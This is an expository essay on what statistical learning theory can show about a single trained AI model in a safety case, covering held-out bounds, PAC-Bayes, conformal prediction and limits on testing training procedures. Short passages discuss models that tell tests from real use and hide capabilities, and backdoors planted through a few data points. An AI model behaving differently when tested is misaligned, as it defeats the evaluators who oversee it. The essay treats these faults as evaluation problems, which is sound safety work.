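# Claims about training procedures and claims about one trained model: what statistical learning theory can contribute to a safety case

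## The two kinds of claim

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Most of its results concern training procedures and describe what happens, on average or with high probability, when someone draws a dataset at random and trains a model on it. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and for AI the system is usually one trained network. Claims about a training procedure and claims about one network both use the vocabulary of risk and probability, so it is easy to offer evidence for one as evidence for the other. Insurers, courts and reliability engineers face a similar difficulty when they reason from a class to one of its members.

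### How a training run produces one network

A neural network is a large calculation made up of simple units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for any input. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes on its training examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For the largest systems, the first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for its intended use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

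The training procedure is everything the developer fixes before training: the architecture, the source of the data, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the schedule and the post-training steps. A training run is one execution of the procedure. Runs involve chance by design, since the weights start from random values and the data arrive in random order. A computer generates these random choices from a starting number called the seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training seed determines which source (web pages, code or mathematics) supplies the next document and the order of the documents within each source.

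In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) write training as a function. The training procedure A takes a dataset D and a seed ξ and returns a model, f = A(D; ξ). A different dataset or seed will generally give a different model, but once the run has ended, the weights are a fixed list of numbers.

Anyone who holds such a list can copy it exactly, so a company can serve millions of people from identical copies. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Every copy has the same faults, so a test of one copy applies to all. A small qualification is that the same weights can answer the same question differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the software that runs a model may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once.

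Repeating the run is much harder than copying its result. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips group their sums differently. The same seed also produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who follows a published recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights. Slight differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

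A training run can be repeated exactly. Donaghy and colleagues did this by fixing the order of every operation, which took about five times the computing resources of ordinary optimised training, and the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made a frontier training system deterministic from end to end. With such measures, a second run produces the same network instead of a new random draw from the procedure. An auditor can then confirm how the network was produced, but learns nothing about how runs with other seeds would have turned out.

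### What a safety case is about

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car making to healthcare have since adopted them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for instance that the model cannot carry out a named harmful task. The evidence might be test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects those results to the claim.

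For a deployed model, the "particular object" is one set of weights, together with the software around it. Assessors already treat it that way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies, notes whether a company ran its final safety tests on the same model version that it released, presumably because results for one version may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues raise a related problem for organisations that build on another company's model. The supplier may update the model without notice, which changes the object of the safety case.

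Feakins and colleagues object that this focus is too narrow, and criticise AI developers' safety cases for covering little besides the decision to deploy. They argue that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test aircraft not crashing is only part of the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, likewise calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), though it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Both proposals widen the evidence to include the training procedure, but the conclusion is still about a single system.

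Westover (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Evidence about the training procedure might help fill that gap, so it matters what such evidence can support.

### Model risk and procedure risk

To define risk we need a loss function ℓ, which scores how bad an output f(X) is when the correct answer is Y. In the simplest version a failure scores 1 and a success 0. Model risk is the expected loss of one fixed model on a new input:

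R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Only the input varies here. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the failure probability per demand: the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its conditions of use. Procedure risk is the average of model risk over the datasets and seeds that the procedure might have drawn:

R(A) = E[R(f)], where f = A(D; ξ)

Luo and Barber warn against confusing the question "what is R(A)?", which is about a training procedure, with "what is R(f)?", which is about one fitted model. Their example is a paper that states that "logistic regression performs well on this problem", a claim about a procedure, and supports it with a test of one fitted model. In a safety case, the temptation is to make the reverse inference, from a procedure's good record to the safety of one model. The right question depends on the purpose. A researcher proposing a new method wants to know about R(A),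 while someone about to deploy a model has more reason to ask about R(f).

People use similar words for three different claims. "The average over runs is low" is about R(A). "Most runs are good" is about the share of runs whose model risk falls below some tolerance. Both are population-level claims, since they describe the distribution of outcomes over training runs. "This run is good" is an individual-model claim about R(f), where f is the model that run produced.

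A low average risk limits the share of bad runs. Risk cannot be negative, so if the average is 0.001, at most one run in ten can have a risk of 0.01 or more. Learning theory offers tighter limits under further conditions. But a procedure can have mostly good runs and still have a worse average than its rival. If 99 runs in 100 produce perfect models and the other produces a model that always fails, the average risk is 0.01, ten times that of a procedure whose every model fails once in 1,000 demands. Unless all runs have the same risk, we cannot determine R(f) for the model being assessed from either the average or the share of bad runs.

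### Three procedures

Suppose a developer could use any of three training procedures.

- Under procedure A, every model fails on 1 demand in 1,000.
- Under procedure B, 999 models in 1,000 never fail and one always fails.
- Under procedure C, one model in 1,000 has a fault that shows only on inputs the tests do not contain. The other 999 never fail.

A and B have the same average risk, 0.001. The average for C depends on how often the dangerous inputs occur in use. If they make up 1 demand in 100, the faulty model has a risk of 0.01 and the procedure has an average risk of 0.00001, which is one hundredth of the average for A and B.

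A and B have the same average failure rate, but the possible outcomes of deploying one model differ greatly. Suppose copies of one deployed model handle a million demands. Under A there will be about 1,000 failures, nearly always between 900 and 1,100. Under B there is a 999 in 1,000 chance of no failures and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million. A regulator who tolerates at most one failure in 10,000 demands would have to reject every model from A but could accept 999 in 1,000 from B.

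Now suppose the developer knows which procedure produced the model and runs ten tests on it, all of them clean.

| Procedure | Average risk | Chance of ten clean tests | What the developer knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 99% | The model fails on 1 demand in 1,000, as before |
| B | 0.001 | 99.9% | The model never fails |
| C | 0.00001 | 100% | The chance of a hidden fault is 1 in 1,000, as before |

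Under B, a single test is enough to rule out a bad model. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior chance of each kind of model by the chance that such a model passes. A bad model from B never passes, so the probability that a model is bad after it passes is (0.001 × 0) / (0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1) = 0. The frequency of bad runs no longer affects the probability that this model is bad.

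Ten tests without a failure change nothing under A, because the models are all alike and ten tests are too few to measure such a small failure rate. More tests would help someone who knew nothing about the training procedure. A model that fails once in 1,000 demands passes 3,000 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so a long enough series of tests can replace the developer's knowledge of the population.

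No such replacement is available under C, because faulty and sound models pass equally often. The calculation becomes (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1) = 0.001. A million further tests from the same pool would not change this figure, so the population frequency remains the main evidence about whether the model is faulty.

Such faults are a practical concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to do this.

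### Exchangeability

Using C's frequency as the probability for one model also requires assuming that the deployed model is exchangeable with the other runs. Runs are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change the joint probability of their outcomes, so a run's position or label carries no information about its outcome.

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn that holds balls of two colours in unknown proportion. An observer who judges the order of the draws uninformative gives "white, then black" the same probability as "black, then white". Fortini and Petrone follow the statistician Bruno de Finetti and treat this equality as an expression of what the observer knows, not as a physical property of the urn.

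Exchangeable draws need not be independent. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) illustrates this with two urns that hold different mixtures of balls. Suppose 90% of the balls are black in one urn and 10% in the other, and someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, then draws from it repeatedly, returning the ball each time. The first ball has a 50% chance of being black. If it is black, it probably came from the mostly black urn, so the chance that the next ball is black rises to 82%. Each draw is evidence about the urn, and therefore about the next draw. Similarly, we can learn something about a run we have not examined from a record of past runs.

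Models trained with different seeds can at first be treated like balls drawn at random from an urn. Someone who knows only that two models came from the same procedure has no reason to expect more trouble from seed 17 than from seed 18. That can change if they learn more about how the deployed model was produced. If the developer trained several models and kept the best, or patched one of them by hand, the deployed model is no longer an ordinary random draw from the training procedure.

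Test results also count as further knowledge. Under B, a clean test distinguishes the model from untested ones by showing that it is one of the 999 sound models. Under C, every model would have passed, so a clean test gives no reason to treat this model differently from the rest.

### How could anyone know C's frequency?

The example assumes that one model in 1,000 is faulty. A real developer would have to estimate that frequency by training many models and counting the faulty ones. By the arithmetic above, it takes about 3,000 training runs to have a 95% chance of producing even one faulty model. At hundreds of millions of dollars per run, that would cost hundreds of billions. Small models are far cheaper to train in bulk, but they come from a different procedure, so someone would have to argue that the frequency of faults among them also applies to the large models.

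Counting also requires a way to tell faulty models from sound ones. A developer with the inputs that expose the fault can try them on the deployed model. The test shows whether that model is faulty, so C becomes B and the frequency is no longer needed. Manufacturers of physical goods often cannot do this. Testing whether a fuse blows at the right current destroys it, so they test some fuses and sell others. A developer can run even a destructive test on an exact copy of the network it means to deploy.

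An assessor might know how often a training procedure produces faulty models but be unable to check the new model for faults. Faults in earlier models may have appeared only after long use, under conditions that nobody can recreate in a test, and the new model has not been used for that long. An outside assessor may have the developer's figures for past runs but no access to the new weights. Or a theory of how training works might predict the frequency of faults without any counting. In the first two cases the evidence comes from other models, so the assessor needs a reason to regard the new one as exchangeable with them. In the third, the assessor needs to check whether the theory's assumptions hold for the procedure that the developer actually ran.

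## What the theorems of learning theory say about one trained model

Statistical learning theory offers several kinds of guarantee that do not require counting faulty runs. Many have the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most some limit", where δ is a small number such as 0.05. The probability may be over the choice of test inputs, training data, seed, or a combination of these. The limit may apply to one model's risk, R(f), or only to an average over many models.

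### Testing a finished model on fresh inputs

The simplest guarantee ignores training altogether. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, starts with a model that is already fixed and n test inputs that come independently from the distribution of inputs in use. Each test is then like tossing a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p = R(f). The binomial formula gives the chance of k or fewer failures:

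P(k or fewer failures) = Σ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to k

After observing k failures, the tester finds the largest p for which this chance is still at least δ. If we call that value U(k), then for any model and any distribution of inputs:

P(R(f) ≤ U(k)) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the test sample is random here. The model is fixed, and its architecture, training data and seed do not appear in the formula. If many testers each drew their own sample, at least a share 1 − δ of them would calculate a correct limit. (Whether 1 − δ is also the probability that this model is within the limit, once the result is in, is a harder question.)

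When no test fails, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and U(0) is just under ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n clean tests give an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is why the developer needed 3,000 clean tests for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example, and would need 3 million for a rate of 1 in a million. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n.

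Hoeffding's inequality is a common shortcut, which gives R(f) ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). Its looseness matters little when failures are frequent. For 38 errors in 100 tests, Langford calculates a 90% interval of 30% to 47% from the exact formula and 26% to 50% from the shortcut. But after 3,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 2.2%, 22 times the exact limit. Langford also criticises reporting the average plus or minus two standard errors. If no test fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so even ten tests would seem to prove that the model never fails.

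The developer must choose the model before seeing the test inputs. Under that condition, Luo and Barber describe evaluating one fitted model as easy when there are enough held-out data, in contrast to evaluating the training procedure. The held-out bound can also hardly be improved. Langford shows that for a model with a high enough failure rate, the bound is wrong for exactly a share δ of test samples. Other guarantees are useful mainly when fresh data are scarce or the data have already influenced the choice of model.

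### Covering every model at once

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same test inputs and releases one that passed them all. A bad version has more chances to pass by luck in 20 attempts, so the usual correction allows each version only a twentieth of δ. The limit after n clean tests becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n, and the developer needs twice as many tests as before to reach the same limit.

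The same reasoning works for any finite number of models M. In the version that Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, use, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a loss between 0 and 1:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(M/δ) / 2m)

Here R̂(f) is the model's average loss on a sample of m examples. The inequality holds for all M models at once (uniform convergence), so the sample can be the training data itself, and it doesn't matter how training picks a model from the class. The class of models is fixed and the training dataset is random. The bound doesn't require a probability distribution over seeds, because it covers the model any seed would produce.

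Uniform convergence therefore applies to the deployed model, but its bound must also hold for the worst model in the class, as Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. This makes the bound extremely loose for neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, so ln M is about 11 million. With 50,000 training examples, the formula allows the true failure rate to exceed the training failure rate by 10.5. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no failure rate can be more than 1.

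Subtler measures of the size of a class include the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes bounds based on these measures as typically vacuous for modern networks too.

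### Averages over randomly drawn networks

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid paying for the whole class. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, someone chooses a probability distribution P over networks, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution Q, called the posterior, which might consist of the trained weights plus random noise. A classic version, due to McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over training datasets:

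average of R(f) over Q ≤ average of R̂(f) over Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. A very large class of networks does not in itself loosen the bound, which is tight if training fits the data without moving Q far from P.

For a given dataset, the limit applies to the average risk over Q, the distribution from which networks are drawn. An average risk of 0.02 is compatible with one network in five having a risk of 0.1, so a developer who deploys one fixed network needs a limit for that network. The average is enough for a system that draws new weights for every input, because it is that system's failure rate. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) studied randomised networks of this kind on four datasets of between 3,751 and 11,183 examples. It compared PAC-Bayes limits,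 calculated without setting any data aside, with held-out limits for ordinary networks tested on 10% of the data. The PAC-Bayes limits were competitive, and using all the data for training helped most when the researchers had deleted much of each dataset.

"Disintegrated" or single-draw bounds provide one. The training data produce a distribution Q, someone draws a single network f from it, and the guarantee is:

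P(|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability now covers both the dataset and the draw, and ε depends on Q, δ and m. Catoni introduced such bounds in 2007, as did Blanchard and Fleuret. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) presents them as a response to a limitation of classical PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold only on average. The additional term can be small; in one version, Viallard and colleagues calculate it as about 0.002 for 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. These bounds require the method of getting from the dataset to Q to be fixed in advance, whereas the classical bound holds for every Q at once. If training involves no randomness, the ordinary PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to the model that training returns, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes.

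A single-draw bound is harder to apply to a network trained in the usual way. Different seeds produce a distribution of networks, but nobody can write that distribution down or calculate its divergence from a prior. Researchers therefore tend to add noise from a known distribution to the trained weights, and the guarantee then covers the noisy network instead of the original.

### From an average over runs to one run

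Other theorems bound only an expected value. One group relies on stability, meaning that the trained model changes little if someone swaps a single training example for another. If no swap can change the loss on any input by more than ε, then the expected gap is also at most ε:

E[R(f) − R̂(f)] ≤ ε

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate limits of this kind by using formal verification to prove how far the weights could move after a swap. Their experiments range from toy problems to training the final classification layer of a large language model. Their main theorem bounds the expected gap, averaged over training datasets with the seed fixed. They only sketch a looser bound for the gap in a single run.

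A second group uses mutual information, which measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|E[R(f) − R̂(f)]| ≤ √(2σ²I / m)

where I is the mutual information and σ is 1/2 for a loss of 0 or 1. The expectation is over datasets and seeds together. Intuitively, a model that has retained little about its particular examples cannot have overfitted them.

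The gap between true risk and training loss can be zero in expectation but large in individual runs. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) constructs a training procedure whose model fails on either every training example or none, depending on the dataset. The true failure rate is about one half in both cases. The positive and negative gaps cancel, so the expected gap is exactly zero, yet in at least half of the runs the true risk exceeds the training loss by 1/4 or more. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small expected gap does not in general imply a small gap in one run.

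To draw conclusions about single runs, we need a bound on the expected absolute gap and a way to get from that average to individual runs. The simplest way is Markov's inequality, P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t for any nonnegative quantity X and positive t. Xu and Raginsky also bound the expected absolute gap, by √(2σ²(I + ln 2)/m). Suppose the mutual information is 10 nats (about 14 bits, far less than a real network would retain) and there are a million training examples. The expected absolute gap is then at most 0.0023. By Markov's inequality, the gap is 0.046 or more in at most 5% of runs, so the bound for 95% of runs is 20 times larger than the bound on the average. For 99.9% of runs, the bound would be 2.3, which is vacuous.

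A sharper theorem by Xu and Raginsky reduces the number of examples needed. To keep the gap within 0.01 in 95% of runs, with the same 10 nats, Markov's inequality requires 21 million examples and their theorem requires about 4 million. For a model chosen independently of the sample, as in a held-out test, 18,400 examples are enough.

The earlier limit on the share of bad runs was Markov's inequality applied to model risk: P(R(f) ≥ t) ≤ R(A)/t. To show that at least 99% of runs have a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to know that the average over runs is no more than 1 in a million. Nobody can improve on this inequality without knowing more about how runs vary. Procedure B meets it exactly, since its average risk and its chance of a risk of 1 are both 0.001. The result is still a population-level claim.

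### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Some systems answer with a range, for example a predicted temperature of 14 to 18 degrees. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing the range so that it contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. In the split version, a developer trains a model on part of the data and measures its errors on n held-out cases. For 90% coverage (α = 0.1), the developer makes the range wide enough to have contained the right answer in slightly more than 90% of the held-out cases. The method works for any model and any data distribution.

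The standard guarantee is marginal, which means that the probability is taken over the training data, the held-out data and the new case together. It is an average over runs, so it can be high even when some runs fail. As Bian and Barber (2022) explain in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, marginal coverage would still be 90% if nine training datasets in ten produced systems whose ranges were always right and the tenth produced a system whose ranges were always wrong.

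Training-conditional coverage is the stronger property that most draws of the data lead to a system with nearly the promised coverage. Vovk proved in 2012 that split conformal prediction has it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the resulting system's miscoverage rate is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 90% and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.039, so at least 95% of draws produce a system that covers at least 86% of new cases. A developer who wants 90% coverage with the same confidence can set the target to 94%.

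Some other conformal methods lack this protection. The jackknife+ retrains the model once for each example, leaving that example out, so every example serves for both training and testing. Bian and Barber proved that, under this method and another called full conformal prediction, some training algorithms give almost no coverage for a share of datasets close to α. The split method's held-out errors are independent of each other once the model is fixed, but the jackknife+ lacks this independence because each example helps train the models tested on the others. A method called CV+, which leaves out large blocks of data at a time, does have a training-conditional guarantee, though with roughly double the miscoverage. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that stable training can also provide such a guarantee.

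Training-conditional coverage is still an average over inputs. A medical system with 90% coverage could be right about every common case and wrong about every patient with a rare condition. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact guarantee that predictions are valid for a given individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

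### Typical behaviour of very large systems

Since the 1980s, physicists have studied learning with methods designed for magnets and other systems of many interacting parts. In a typical calculation, a simple "teacher" rule labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from m of them. The physicist then derives the learning curve, which is the student's average error as a function of m. The results are often precise where the bounds of learning theory are loose, because they describe the typical case instead of the worst case. They hold in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples both go to infinity in a fixed ratio.

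A learning curve is an average over training datasets, so it directly describes R(A). It also describes a single network if the risk is "self-averaging", meaning that differences between runs shrink to nothing as the system grows. Ordinary least squares is an example. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of d independent Gaussian inputs plus some noise, and the d weights are estimated from m = 2d examples. The average error due to imperfect estimates is the noise variance times d/(m − d − 1), which is close to the noise variance itself. A single run typically differs from this average by a fraction of about 2/√d, which is 20% for 100 weights, 2% for 10,000 and 0.2% for a million. At the largest size, almost any run will therefore have nearly the predicted error.

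One quantity may concentrate in this way while another does not. Samples of a cold magnet all have nearly the same energy, but some are magnetised upwards and others downwards, and the average magnetisation of zero describes none of them. Similarly, networks could have nearly the same overall error and still differ on one kind of input. A hidden fault like the one in procedure C is either present or absent in each run, so the outcome of a single run becomes predictable only if the chance of a fault approaches 0 or 1 as networks grow. A learning curve for overall error gives no reason to expect that.

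The calculations also require a mathematical description of the data. Assuming Gaussian inputs and a simple teacher makes the problem solvable, but such data are very different from the text developers use to train language models.

### How tight the bounds are for language models

Language models have far more weights than the million-weight network above. The most successful bounds avoid this problem by counting the bits needed to describe a model, so they can be tight even for a network with billions of weights if it has a short description.

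Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it with rewards for answers that a computer can check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The original model is fixed before this training, so only the change to its weights needs describing. They first trained a "teacher" version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a "student" with very few to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's.

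Their theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training problems and the randomness in the model's answers, every possible update satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√s) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the length of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and s is the number of answers sampled for each. With 500,000 problems and 64 answers each, an update of 5,000 bits costs 6.6 percentage points of accuracy. An update of 160 million bits, or 10 million ordinary 16-bit numbers, would cost more than 1,000 points. Because the guarantee covers every update at once, it applies to the particular student that training produced, though the more accurate teacher has no useful guarantee.

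Zhu and colleagues obtained guaranteed accuracies, at 95% confidence, that were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. This is impressive for a bound that uses only training data. But a guarantee at least 6 points below measured accuracy cannot establish a failure rate under 6%, even for a student that makes no mistakes. A held-out test is far more precise. If the 500,000 problems had been new to the model, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed an accuracy less than 0.2 points below the measured one. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

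Bounds on text prediction are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's average loss when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the model is in effect choosing among twice as many tokens.

| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Guaranteed limit | Random guessing |
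|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

GPT-2 Small's measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens. The better of its two guarantees shows only that the loss is no worse than choosing among 29,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. That guarantee is non-vacuous, but far too weak to distinguish a good model from a very bad one.

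Another approach keeps the weights fixed and applies the bound to the choice of prompt. There are far fewer prompts than weight settings, but for prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln M is still about 216, and with 100 examples the uniform convergence formula gives a limit above 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses PAC-Bayes with a more informative prior, which gives some prompts more probability than others before any examples are seen.

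These results concern average accuracy or average prediction loss. A safety case is often about rare and serious failures, which contribute very little to either average.

### New inputs must come from the assumed distribution

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Langford says that the only unverifiable assumption in his framework is that examples are drawn independently from that distribution, and that the strength of all his results depends on it. Test inputs may also fail to be independent. If a tester writes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30, the 3,000 may contain little more information than the original 30.

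We can calculate how much a change of distribution could matter. Let q be the total variation distance between test inputs and inputs in use, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1:

risk in use ≤ risk on test inputs + q

More tests reduce only the first term. Suppose that 3,000 tests without a failure give a limit of 0.1%, and that 1% of inputs in use are of a kind the tests never include. If the two distributions otherwise match, the limit on risk in use is 1.1%, and further testing could not bring it below 1%, which is the risk of procedure C's faulty model.

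The problem is worse if a model can recognise tests. Given equal numbers of test inputs and real ones, no method can tell them apart with an accuracy above (1 + q)/2. If a model tells them apart with 75% accuracy, q must be at least 0.5. The upper bound on its risk in use is then above 50%, however well it did in the tests.

Some methods allow for a known type of change. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) covers the case where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, for instance, the risk is at most ten times as high, but someone still has to justify the figure of ten. Formal verification can prove that a network answers correctly throughout a region of inputs, but Walker and Lomuscio show that how much such a proof tightens a bound depends on how often inputs fall in that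 region. That frequency also changes with the distribution.

The most direct remedy is to collect correctly labelled inputs from the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues show that if those inputs had no influence on the choice of model, the penalty for the length of the model's description disappears. The procedure is then a held-out test in the new conditions.

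## Testing a training procedure and testing a trained model

A held-out test needs one trained model and fresh inputs. To measure procedure risk as directly, a developer would need many fresh training runs, each on its own dataset. For ordinary errors on inputs the developer can sample, a claim about one model is therefore much easier to establish than a claim about the procedure that produced it.

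### The blood-cell instrument and the junk-mail filter

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) explains the distinction with two products. The first is a medical instrument that classifies blood cells. Its maker trains a classifier on cells labelled by an expert and puts that classifier into the instruments it sells, so the maker needs to know R(f). The second is an email program that learns to filter junk mail. Its maker ships a learning algorithm that will train a different filter on each user's messages, so the maker needs to know R(A). A company that serves copies of one language model resembles the instrument maker, while one that fine-tunes a separate model for every customer is closer to the email company.

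If the instrument maker has plenty of cells, it can set some aside, count the classifier's mistakes on them and calculate a binomial interval for its error rate. Dietterich notes that the classifier doesn't have to come from a learning algorithm; someone could have written its rules after interviewing an expert. The email company has a harder task because its results also vary with the training data and the algorithm's internal randomness. It has to run the algorithm several times to measure that variation.

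For algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test. Each of two algorithms trains a model on the same data, and the test counts the inputs that only one of the models gets wrong. He warns that the test doesn't measure variation between training sets or seeds, so it supports a conclusion about the algorithms only if that variation is small. The same restriction applies to a developer who can do only one full-scale training run.

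### How much data a test of the procedure requires

Luo and Barber call the two questions EvaluateModel and EvaluateAlg. They ask how much a tester can learn about EvaluateAlg by experiment alone, given N examples and a procedure that trains on n examples at a time. In what they call a black-box test, the tester can run the procedure any finite number of times, on subsets of the N examples, on simulated data, or on datasets designed in response to earlier results. The tester can inspect every resulting model but cannot read the training code. Cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the same data in turn, is a black-box test.

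Suppose the tester wants to certify that R(A) is below some threshold τ. Luo and Barber require the test to be valid without assumptions: for any procedure and any data distribution, if R(A) is really τ or more, the chance of a false certificate must be at most α. The power of the test is the chance that it certifies a procedure whose risk really is below τ. For a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that

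power ≤ α × (1 + (τ − R(A)) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

where R_max is the risk of the worst possible model. (The exact theorem has a slightly larger number in place of τ, but the difference is negligible for large datasets.) If the loss has no upper limit, the power never exceeds α, so the tester might as well issue certificates at random.

The most favourable case is a procedure that always produces perfect models. With R_max = 1 and α = 0.05, the limit is then 0.05/(1 − τ)^(N/n). With one training set's worth of data, a tester who tries to show that the procedure beats coin-flipping will succeed at most 10% of the time. The next table gives the amount of data at which the limit reaches 100% and compares it with the amount needed for a held-out test of one perfect model.

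| Failure rate to rule out | Extra examples for one model | Total data for the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4.3 training sets |
| 1% | 299 | 298 training sets |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,994 training sets |

If a training set contains a million examples, the tester needs 299 further examples to rule out a 1% failure rate for the model, but about 298 million to rule it out for the procedure. The numbers in the last two columns are so similar because the tester learns about as much about the procedure from a whole training run as about a model from one test input. Luo and Barber describe a crude test that splits the data into batches of n + 1, trains on n examples from each batch and tests the resulting model on the one left over. They show that this test comes close to the theoretical limit, so cleverer ways of reusing the data can improve on it very little.

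The proof compares a good procedure with a sabotaged version of it. There are infinitely many possible training examples and the test makes finitely many runs, so there is always some example that the test is almost certain never to use. The sabotaged procedure trains normally unless its dataset contains that example, in which case it returns the worst possible model. Suppose the example appears in one training set in 100. The sabotaged procedure then has an average risk of about 1%, so a valid test for τ = 0.01 can certify it at most 5% of the time. But a tester with one training set's worth of data has a 99% chance of never encountering the example, and in that case the two procedures give identical results in every run. The test can therefore certify the good procedure only slightly more than 5% of the time. With 298 training sets, the tester would have a 95% chance of encountering the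 example.

The sabotaged procedure resembles procedure B from the earlier example. Procedure B rarely produces a bad model, but when it does, the model fails every test. Much of the difficulty in certifying a procedure therefore comes from bad runs that might have happened, but someone deploying one model can check whether the run that produced it was bad.

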